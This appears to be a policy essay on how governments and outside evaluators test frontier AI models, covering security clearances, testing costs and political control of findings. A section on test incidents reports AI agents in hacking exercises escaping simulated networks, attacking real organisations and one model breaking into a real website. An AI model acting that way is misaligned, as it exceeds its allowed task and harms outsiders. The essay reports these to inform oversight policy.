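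Nationality is a bigger obstacle than processing time for AI researchers, many of whom work outside the country they were born in. The United States clears only its own citizens, with rare exceptions. Britain is more open, and not every job at its AI Security Institute (AISI) needs vetting. But AISI tells applicants that a Counter-Terrorist Check or Security Check usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting at least ten. A researcher who moved to London to join AISI when it opened in 2023 would normally have to wait until 2033 for Developed Vetting.

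In autumn 2025, AISI advertised for a scientist to join its chemical and biological team. According to IT Jobs Watch, the post required Developed Vetting (DV), which is "largely restricted to UK nationals". The scientist would help define which AI abilities signal a higher risk and review developers' own tests. The DV requirement suggests that AISI considers this work of judging risk its most sensitive. An institute could probably give a foreign colleague without DV much of the testing itself.

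### Clearing a company

An American company needs a clearance of its own before its staff can do classified work. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, sets out the process:

1. A government body or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company by showing that it needs classified information. The company can't apply for itself.
2. The company sends in its ownership records and forms within 20 days, and its key managers' fingerprints and investigation requests within 45.
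3. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) looks at who controls the company. A senior manager, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats must all have clearances.
4. If foreigners own or influence the company, it has to agree on measures to limit their control.
5. The company needs separate approval to keep secrets on its own premises, which covers the rooms and storage.

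DCSA publishes no typical waiting time for a facility clearance. In December 2025 it said it returns 67% of applications as incomplete. *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance* (Mudd, Johns and Wagner, 2020) gives an average of 180 days and says that dealing with foreign ownership could take about a year. Those Pentagon figures are old, but Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for start-ups, also says that negotiating over foreign control makes the process longer.

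Britain has a similar approval for firms that hold secret material on their own premises, and firms there also need a sponsor. Waiting times are hard to find. In *Defence*, Jarvis (2026) declined to tell Parliament the longest time a small firm had waited, saying that such details could prejudice national security.

These rules suit companies that already sell to the Pentagon. A nonprofit funded by donations has no obvious sponsor, and an evaluator from another country would have to set up an American company and then deal with that company's foreign ownership. But the government decides whom to sponsor, so if METR's staff can't see a classified threat report, that is partly because no agency has requested access for them.

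### Who does the secret testing

The link between CAISI and the agencies that hold the secrets is TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes its launch in November 2024. CAISI chairs it, and the first members came from:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
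- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

Taskforce members lend specialists and equipment, write tests together and jointly attack models. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, and through the taskforce its small civilian team can get advice from people who know the classified information. Members don't all have the same access to models. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), in April 2026 the NSA and CAISI could use Claude Mythos Preview but CISA, which helps civilian networks defend themselves, couldn't.

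Since June the NSA has had the leading role in judging AI models' hacking ability. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed over who should evaluate models, as Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026) reported in May. Under the executive order, developers may give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised this voluntary framework in August. Late that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but he didn't say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one.

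Developers can refuse to provide access, but they can't stop the NSA from labelling their models. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that the label depends on a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The NSA may well be right about most models, but its test could contain an ordinary mistake, such as a broken tool that makes a strong model look weak. The developer's engineers would be the most likely to spot it.

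Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit over how little federal agencies disclose about their testing. In June, after reports that officials had halted CAISI's publications, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible and work with the NSA. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that open findings help every later researcher.

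In Britain, AISI both tests models and has links to the intelligence services. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Ministers give few details. A March 2026 parliamentary answer in Hansard says only that AISI works with "the national security community and government experts". Some classified information can also be shared between countries. Herbie Bradley told CEPA that AISI's partnership with the US government was "very robust", and the article attributes this to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group that includes both countries.

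### Does secrecy require government testers?

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a hostile group is stuck on one technical problem, and a new model arrives for 30 days of testing. A cleared official can write a test for that problem the same afternoon and ask the agency's analysts about odd results. An evaluator without cleared staff would wait about eight months for each Top Secret clearance, and its foreign researchers might never qualify. Officials couldn't tell the evaluator why this test mattered more than the others. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible with some of the most sensitive material.

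The wait for security clearances is a good reason to have cleared testers ready before a model arrives, but a weaker reason to make them government employees. Testers wait for a clearance once, not for every model, so an evaluator that started now could have cleared staff for next year's models. Government employees need vetting too. AISI's foreign staff are no closer to getting Developed Vetting than they would be at Apollo Research, and a new CAISI employee without a clearance can't read a secret report.

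Private workers already do a great deal of secret work. The American government continuously vets roughly 984,000 people in private industry, according to ClearanceJobs. The national laboratories in TRAINS are mostly run by contractors. One of them, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), is run for the Energy Department by Battelle, a nonprofit that employs the laboratory's scientists. The people who look after nuclear secrets are often not officials, which weakens the case for letting only officials test models against those secrets. Britain has cleared outsiders too, and the Alan Turing Institute has advertised defence research posts that require DV.

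The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using outside evaluators to check the NSA, which now both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it. It suggests research centres that work mainly for the government, including MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and rules against most outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. But they depend on the Defense Department's money, so they would probably be better at catching the NSA's technical errors than at resisting pressure from the Pentagon.

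The government can't easily hire people who have a clearance and are also among the best at drawing out a model's abilities. People with clearances and people with that skill have developed as separate groups, and few of the best-known AI evaluators began as defence contractors. Sponsoring ten people at METR and Irregular for clearances would cost little and be a good test of whether the shortage is real.

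### Sharing the work without sharing the secrets

Governments can also split a test so that most of the people working on it never see anything classified. For example, an outside team can write open questions on a related subject, and officials can check them against secret ones. DualChem is a step towards this, because government specialists advised on its scope. CAISI could also put its own secret questions to the same 30 or so models. If the models that did well on DualChem also did well on the secret questions, Scale AI's DualChem score could serve as a warning sign for the next model.

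Comparing models' scores on the outside team's open questions with their scores on the secret ones could easily mislead officials. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so both scores would rise together even if the open questions did not test the one step that matters. Officials would have to look for models that do unusually well on the secret questions for their general level of ability, and check whether those models also stand out on the open test. They would have to repeat this check as models change. The outside team could also miss the chance to learn from its mistakes, because officials may be unable to tell it which questions were poor or why.

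Under a second arrangement, officials convert secret information into a form they can share. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has tried this with Anthropic, and began testing Claude in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The location matters because anyone who types a secret question into a company's ordinary service discloses it to the company.

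After a year, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Officials had written the list so that people without access to the underlying secrets could use it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial prompts from the NNSA's examples, and the NNSA checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

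Those percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were worrying. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a program that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations could still classify all 80 correctly. Since real users seldom ask about nuclear weapons, even a small error rate could mean that most flagged conversations were innocent. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed another program to separate them from the real concerns.

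The larger loss is harder to measure because Anthropic can't look for a danger that the NNSA left off the list, and the test prompts came from the NNSA's own examples, so they probably have the same gaps. The NNSA checked artificial prompts because Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither side could check the whole system. The safeguard is still much better than one Anthropic could have built alone, and the company planned to share the approach with other developers.

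Outside evaluators can also build the testing software and leave officials to load the secret questions and run them on a secure computer. This works well for fixed question sets but badly for elicitation, because the transcripts of a secret test are also secret, and the engineers who know the software best couldn't read them to see what went wrong. Having one cleared engineer from the outside team work in the government's building would solve much of this.

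### How often secrets change the answer

The argument for in-house testing would be much easier to judge if governments knew how often classified information changes a conclusion. Testers could find out with little extra work. Before seeing any intelligence, they would write down what they would tell ministers and the developer based on open evidence alone. They would then review the intelligence and record whether their advice changed and why.

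Suppose CAISI had checked whether classified information changed its advice in 40 evaluations. If it had done so in 12, a government would need cleared testers for most of its important work. If it had done so in only one, outside evaluators could do nearly all the testing, unless that case involved a weapon that could kill thousands. The reasons for the changes would matter as much as the number. If the intelligence mostly showed that testers had asked the wrong questions, cleared people would have to help write the tests. If it mostly changed what a score meant, outsiders could write and run the tests, and officials could judge the results in private.

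A government could publish the totals for nuclear, biological, chemical and hacking tests without revealing much to an enemy. Somebody other than the agency that supplied the intelligence should decide whether it made a difference, since few agencies will report that their own intelligence didn't help. The congressional intelligence committees, or the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, could check a sample of the records.

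## Testing capacity, cost and the risks of running tests

Recording how often intelligence changes a conclusion would be quick, but testers are short of time because developers release new models every few weeks. Even a very skilled team is of limited use if its results arrive after the model's release.

### How many testers the releases require

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Hansard, or about 15 a year. Its current rate is probably higher, since it reported in December 2025 that it had tested more systems than ever before. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements with developers.

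*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between April 2025 and April 2026. The list covers only the models in the study and includes none from Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company, so two dozen major releases a year is a cautious guess.

If each of the 24 needs testing in four risk areas and each test takes three weeks, that makes 288 weeks of testing a year. If three people share each test and a tester works 44 weeks a year, a government needs 288 × 3 ÷ 44, or about 20 full-time testers. Stein and colleagues suggest about a dozen people per threat, which raises the number to about 79.

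AISI could supply 20 testers from its more than 100 technical staff, but supplying 79 would leave few people for research. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), from the UK government, calls AISI's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body, so other governments are unlikely to supply 79 testers soon. If CAISI still has a dozen people, they could test 14 releases a year with three people per test, provided they did nothing else.

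Testers also have to replace tests that have become too easy. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI has built. AISI now needs a harder one, and outsiders can do much of the building, as they did for its earlier simulations.

A law could also increase the number of things to test. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that compulsory testing would have to cover either the bare model or an agent with tools and network access. If it covered both with separate tests, the estimate would double to about 39 testers, or 157 with a dozen testers per test.

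Model releases also cluster. On McFadyen and colleagues' list, November, December and February each had two releases, while June, July, October and January had none. The table shows how many testers a government would need at once, using the same four risk areas.

| Models under test at the same time | 3 people per test | 12 people per test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | 48 |
| Two | 24 | 96 |
| Four | 48 | 192 |

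A team of 20 is short of people when two models arrive together. If the government hired enough people to test four models at once, most of them would have no model to test for much of the year, though they could write new tests in the meantime.

Paying outside evaluators would increase the total number of testers but do little to relieve peaks in demand. An evaluator's other customers want their tests in the same weeks, because they are all waiting for the same models. A large consulting firm can move people over from other work, but a specialist like METR mostly can't.

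Testing fewer models in depth is cheaper. McFadyen and colleagues had results for ten models on AISI's short hacking tasks, but for only five on "The Last Ones", the long simulated attack. Two dozen releases a year is few compared with the 600 car models NHTSA watches, so a rich government could do all the testing itself. A poorer one would have to choose which models or risks to skip.

### What longer runs cost

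Testers used to stop a model after a modest number of tokens, because older models rarely got much further with more. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with Irregular in March 2026, found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. When AISI raised its limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, models solved about 8% of its tasks for the first time.

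Each doubling of the token allowance raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds 4 points, going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, a little over four doublings, adds about 17 points. Adding another 17 points would take 1 billion tokens. The AI Security Institute later found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly with the time a skilled person would take to do it, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's.

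At the 50 million limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular paid under $1 for easy challenges, up to $20 for most others and nearly $100 for a few. AISI has a set of 71 short hacking tasks and gives each model five attempts at each, or 355 attempts per model. The next table scales the average cost in proportion to the limit, which probably overstates the cost because a run stops when the model succeeds.

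| Tokens allowed per attempt | Average cost per attempt | One model | 24 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $10 | $3,550 | $85,000 |
| 500 million | $100 | $35,500 | $852,000 |
| 1 billion | $200 | $71,000 | $1.7 million |

At today's token limit, a year of computing costs less than one CAISI tester's salary. Three people working for three weeks at AISI's middle pay, with pensions, would cost about $37,000, ten times as much as the computing for one model. Computing would cost more than staff above roughly 500 million tokens. An allowance of 1 billion tokens would cost $1.7 million. That is about 2% of AISI's yearly budget, but for a nonprofit it would equal the pay of six METR engineers at the lowest salary METR advertised.

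These figures cover one set of hacking tasks. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token allowance, so question sets in biology and chemistry may stay cheap to run.

Long runs also take up much of the testing period. Anthropic has described hacking tests in which a single run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. A tester who rewrites a prompt after such a run may wait more than a day to see whether the change helped, which leaves time for perhaps ten rounds in three weeks.

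Testers are looking for ways to cut the cost of testing. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which stops running a test once the result is precise enough. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If two out of ten attempts succeed and each attempt costs $10, the cost per success is $50. This figure is high when the token limit is low, because the model rarely succeeds. It falls as the limit increases, then rises again as the model wastes tokens on runs that have little chance of succeeding. An evaluator could set the limit where the cost per success is lowest. That seems reasonable for judging what an ordinary criminal could afford, but a hostile government would pay for more tokens, so a tester who stopped there could miss a dangerous ability.

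A contract would have to fix other choices besides the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit answers up to 999 times, and in half of the main runs told them whether each answer was right. Repeated submissions improved performance on every benchmark where they studied this. A contractor that obeyed the token limit but allowed only one submission could save money and report lower performance.

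### Tests that reached real people

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, AI agents had gone beyond the simulated networks and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed and AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had stopped the agents.

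AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, three days after the behaviour began. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had accepted this risk with weaker models and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve legitimately.

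AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes. Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, and AISI controls more tightly what the agents can reach. Live monitoring can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. AISI also designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. With the National Cyber Security Centre's help, AISI had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain therefore went without the riskiest tests for about two months, and several AISI teams spent part of that time on security.

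Irregular could not cover the gap as a second supplier because it had also paused tests that week. The models it was testing were supposed to work offline, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models then broke into a real website because the site's name matched the fictional target's. A Meta model also attacked an outside service during Irregular's testing, according to eWEEK.

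Anthropic found four similar incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner, where an error had left internet access open. It found three in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, and Anthropic missed it until August. Outside partners now have to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they can run unreleased models without safeguards.

These incidents are too few to show whether government or private testers are safer. AISI took a known risk and caught the result within days, while the other failures came from an error that nobody noticed, in one case for months. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI wants METR to review AISI's as well. Using METR makes these reviews more independent, but it takes up the time of one of the few groups that could test the next model.

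### Who pays for the damage

If government employees run a test that damages a company's computers, the government is the clear party to sue. Britain's Crown Proceedings Act lets people sue the government over its employees' negligence much as they would sue a private employer. The US Federal Tort Claims Act also covers employees, with exceptions, but excludes contractors. A company harmed by a contractor's test would usually have to sue the contractor, and a small one, such as a nonprofit with 30 staff, couldn't pay for damage as large as a week's shutdown at a hospital.

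The contractor may share the fault with the developer, which supplied a model without its usual filters, and with a ministry that may have asked for a realistic test with internet access. OpenAI's account of the July incidents covers who notified whom and who stopped the tests, but doesn't mention compensation.

A sensible contract would make whoever controlled the setting that caused the damage pay for it. If the ministry orders open internet access, as AISI chose for its own test, the ministry should pay. If the contractor connects a sealed system to the internet by mistake, the contractor should pay up to the limit of its required insurance, and the government should cover the rest. Promising to cover everything would give the contractor less reason to be careful, but without any promise, small evaluators might refuse the riskiest tests, which governments need most.

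Running the contractor's test on a government computer would avoid part of the argument, because one party would control the network, the monitoring and the off switch. Each nonprofit would also not have to build its own secure system.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that independent evaluators lack legal protection and that many researchers don't report the flaws they find. It offers wording that developers can adopt to protect research done in good faith, but a developer's promise not to sue a tester doesn't bind the owner of a website that the tester's agent attacks. The paper's proposal for a centre that passes reports to every affected company would be more useful here, because Irregular had to tell several developers about one faulty environment.

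### What a small country can do

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and gave it A$30 million over four years, or A$7.5 million (about US$5 million) a year. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026) notes that the British institute gets 16 times as much and calls for A$100 million a year. If a tester costs A$250,000 a year including overheads, 20 testers would take two thirds of the current budget, and 79 would cost more than twice the full budget.

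Chaney, an Australian MP, credits the funding of Britain's AISI for its early access to models such as Mythos. Money probably helps, but Anthropic later withheld a model from AISI. Australia has no domestic developer of Anthropic's size and would have less to bargain with.

The recent incidents mean that institutes must also pay for security precautions, and one that tests three models a year needs nearly the same precautions as one that tests 30. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, tells organisations that run high-risk tests to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, give it only short-lived credentials, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

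Specialising is the cheapest way to do serious testing. On the assumptions used earlier, covering one risk area for all 24 releases takes about five testers, who would cost Australia A$1.25 million a year. Four countries with five testers each could cover all four areas. Some areas would go untested if one country cut its budget, or if a developer gave its model to only some of the four. Each country would also need six testers, one more than it would have, when two models arrived together.

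Countries could divide the work through an existing body. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore led tests in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on hacking. The exercise aimed to improve methods, so it was practice for sharing the work. In May 2026 Australia and Britain agreed to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings.

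Sharing findings is much easier than sharing unreleased models, which would require the developers' consent. Every additional team that holds a model or its test results could also leak them. A small institute could start with models that anyone can download. AISI found that the best of these matched the hacking skills of private models released four to seven months earlier. If Britain shares its findings on a private model quickly, Australia may have a few months to prepare before criminals can download something similar.

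Buying tests suits a country that needs them only occasionally. It could pay an outside evaluator to study one local concern, such as scams in a language that the large institutes don't test. But it would still need to be what Kettl calls a smart buyer and, for an unreleased model, it would need the developer's consent. For Australia, the best use of A$7.5 million is probably one specialist team, a regular exchange of results with Britain, and a few purchased tests in areas that nobody else covers.

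### The missing price

Nobody has published what a complete evaluation costs. AISI's $10 figure covers the computing for one attempt, not the staff, the secure system or the cost of building the test. The building cost per evaluation depends on how many models the test can be used on. A simulation that cost $500,000 to build would add $25,000 to the cost of each evaluation if it was useful for 20 models, and $250,000 if the first two models beat it and it had to be replaced.

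A government that knew the full costs could work out how many tests justify having its own team. Suppose five specialists and a secure system cost Australia A$2.25 million a year, and an outside evaluator charges A$150,000 per test. The team is cheaper above 15 tests a year, so a country that wants all 24 releases tested should hire, while one that wants six should buy them for A$900,000. If the evaluator charged A$400,000, hiring would be cheaper even for six. In-house teams and outside evaluators would also have to report how long they take to deliver findings after receiving a model, because even a cheap test is worth much less if its findings arrive after the release.

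Measured staff time would also show whether a test takes closer to three people or a dozen, which affects the staffing estimate more than anything else. AISI could get this from its staff records. The European Commission is well placed to publish the same data for contractors, since it divided its purchase of AI safety work by type of risk.

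## Political influence over test findings

Even when testers finish a report before a model's release, officials, ministers or a company's lawyers can change its findings, delay them until the model is on sale, or keep them from the public. They sometimes have good reasons, since a report that explains how to get around a model's safeguards would help criminals. But they may also want to protect a company, a trade policy or their own reputation, and outsiders who never see the report can't tell which reason applied.

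### The June order in Washington

On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials behind the pause. The pause would last while agencies carried out the executive order on AI testing that the president had signed a week earlier. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

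Later accounts are based on that story. Budd, the Republican senator who wrote to the White House that month, cited nothing else as evidence of the order to stop publishing. The public evidence for the order is therefore largely one newspaper's anonymous sources. The order was probably real, though, as White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not deny it when she told the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

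The stated reason was security, as officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Rivalry between officials may have mattered too. The Journal called the executive order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

Security is a good reason to leave details out of a report but a weak reason to stop publishing reports altogether. In the spring, AISI published Mythos Preview's scores on hacking tests, which showed readers how dangerous the model was without teaching them how to attack anything.

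The halt was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", but CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, nine days after finishing it. UK AISI and CAISI followed with Kimi K3 six days later. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI still issues guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments in late November on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they couldn't do alone.

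All three assessments cover Chinese models. The model assessments that NIST lists from CAISI since it took that name in June 2025 seem to be about Chinese models too. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, so it must have kept most of its findings private well before anyone ordered it to. The order may have stopped reports on American models that CAISI was about to publish, or it may only have confirmed what CAISI was already doing.

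Somebody who reads only CAISI's reports learns the weaknesses of Chinese models and almost nothing about American ones, which suits an administration that wants to sell American AI abroad. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an American model released some six months earlier, and found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. Those results may be entirely right. One innocent explanation for the imbalance is that anyone can download the Chinese models, and no agreement with a developer limits what CAISI may publish about them.

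The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August that CAISI had reportedly left this out of its latest evaluations. The words "as appropriate" probably made the omission easy, since they let officials stop publishing the results without breaking the instruction.

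Khanna also asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and taken down web pages about its testing agreements with developers, and wanted answers by 1 September. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, but Budd had written on 26 June, calling for CAISI to resume publishing research on frontier AI models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In early August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its wider policy on access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Members of both parties wanted more openness, but for different reasons. Budd argued that published research helps American developers, while Khanna was worried about propaganda.

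### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect people still working there. CAISI had been without a permanent director since July, so it had no one in a secure position to refuse the request.

Critics fear that findings on hacking or biological weapons could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". One of them, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, said she hoped government AI institutes would have nonpartisan experts. She already favoured private auditors and co-wrote the Federation's proposal for them, and fears of political influence strengthen the case for that plan. Nobody has identified a CAISI finding that the White House changed.

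Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. Events in June lend this some support. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the government forced them offline, but that its results had little influence on the decision. A few people the president listened to made that decision. Britain's AISI is much closer to the country's leadership. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while serving as AISI's chief technology officer, and in Transformer's view AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does.

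Leung could brief the prime minister every morning without AISI needing the prime minister's approval for its reports. The informality in the American story is worrying because an informal request to soften a paragraph may leave no record, whereas a formal order leaves a document that Congress can demand and a court can read. If the request came from one of the White House offices that only advise the president, the freedom of information law wouldn't cover that office.

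### Secret rules for secret tests

The testing that the June executive order created is even harder to check. According to Budd, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA together set the threshold for the models it covers, and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. Career staff are the most likely to object if asked to change a result, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says CISA has lost a third of its workforce and nearly all its senior career officials.

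The administration hasn't published the rules either. It finalised its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the text was still unreleased. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that brought the lawsuit Hale described, got 132 pages of records in mid-September, but they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Around the start of November, the National Cyber Director's office refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

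Classifying a test result can be proper, but classifying the rules prevents outsiders from checking whether officials followed them. If the framework required officials to report to the developer within ten days and they took sixty, the developer might never know it had grounds for complaint.

Taylor (2026), who set up the American centre, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that benchmarks for powerful systems have to be public and easy to interpret. But fully public questions would soon end up in models' training data. A government could publish the method, the scoring rule and the pass mark but withhold the questions, as Scale AI did with DualChem's. That would be enough to show whether officials had moved the pass mark after seeing a score.

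### AISI and Parliament

Britain gives ministers at least as much formal control. AISI is part of a ministry, its director is a civil servant, and no law gives it a right to publish. A minister who disliked a draft report could stop it without issuing a public order.

Ministers also decide which tests to confirm publicly. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. According to Hansard, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where possible. Five months later a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested two of Anthropic's models before launch. This disclosure did no obvious harm, so the January policy looks more like a matter of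 convenience than of security.

Parliament has had trouble reaching AISI directly rather than through ministers. In July the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and work. On 7 September the committee's chair wrote to AISI's director that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had just offered a date, but it was during the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be away. Byrne called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

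The delay may have been ordinary disorganisation. AISI discovered on 28 July that its test agents had attacked real organisations, and it spent August tightening security. But it could still have answered the letter, and the committee was gathering evidence on the subjects AISI studies. Even at a prompt meeting, AISI's director could hardly tell MPs that a minister had blocked a report, because by long-standing convention British civil servants speak to committees on their minister's behalf.

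AISI's publications are the best evidence that ministers don't often interfere. During 2026 it published its hacking results for Mythos Preview and, with CAISI, for Kimi K3. In September it reported publicly that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models, although the government has been courting OpenAI. It also published an account of its own failure in July. An institute under tight political control would probably have withheld at least that last report.

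The record is still incomplete on the Lords claim about Fable 5 and Mythos. If AISI did find those weaknesses before the launch, that finding would most embarrass both the company and the ministers who rely on its cooperation.

### Loper Bright and Slaughter

The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court rulings will make it harder for American government testers to stay neutral. Under *Loper Bright*, decided in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. *Slaughter* makes it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress meant to be independent. That case began when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for specific failings.

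Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under a federal clearinghouse because they conclude that neutral technical oversight by independent agencies will erode. The president can't dismiss an auditor's staff, but a government tester with an unwelcome result works under officials who answer to the White House.

Neither ruling changes much for CAISI as it is now. It was never an independent agency, since it sits under the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at will, and it has no law of its own for judges to reinterpret. The obvious remedy is for Congress to create an AI testing commission whose members a president couldn't easily remove, but after *Slaughter* the courts might strike down that protection.

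The same ruling would harm the clearinghouse. A president could replace its leaders with people who accredited friendly auditors or assigned the most lenient auditor to the most favoured company. The Federation's argument leaves out that *Loper Bright* might help the auditors here. If the clearinghouse withdrew an auditor's accreditation for political reasons and the auditor sued, the judge would interpret the law without deferring to the clearinghouse. But the case could take two years, and by then the company would have replaced the model several times. Kalkar and colleagues list political and ideological conflict among the problems with licensed testing that still need research, which seems about right.

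### Whether outsiders are freer

Outside evaluators don't answer to a minister, but somebody usually has a say over what they publish.

| Arrangement | Who can hold back a finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Government team | Ministers or White House officials | The June order to CAISI |
| Classified government testing | The NSA and the White House | The unpublished framework |
| Evaluator with a government contract | The agency, through the contract's terms or by ending it | The EU owns what its contractors produce |
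| Evaluator working inside a developer | The developer, through its access terms | Anthropic's redactions in a METR study |
| Licensed tester that a developer pays | The developer, and the licensing body | Too new to have one |

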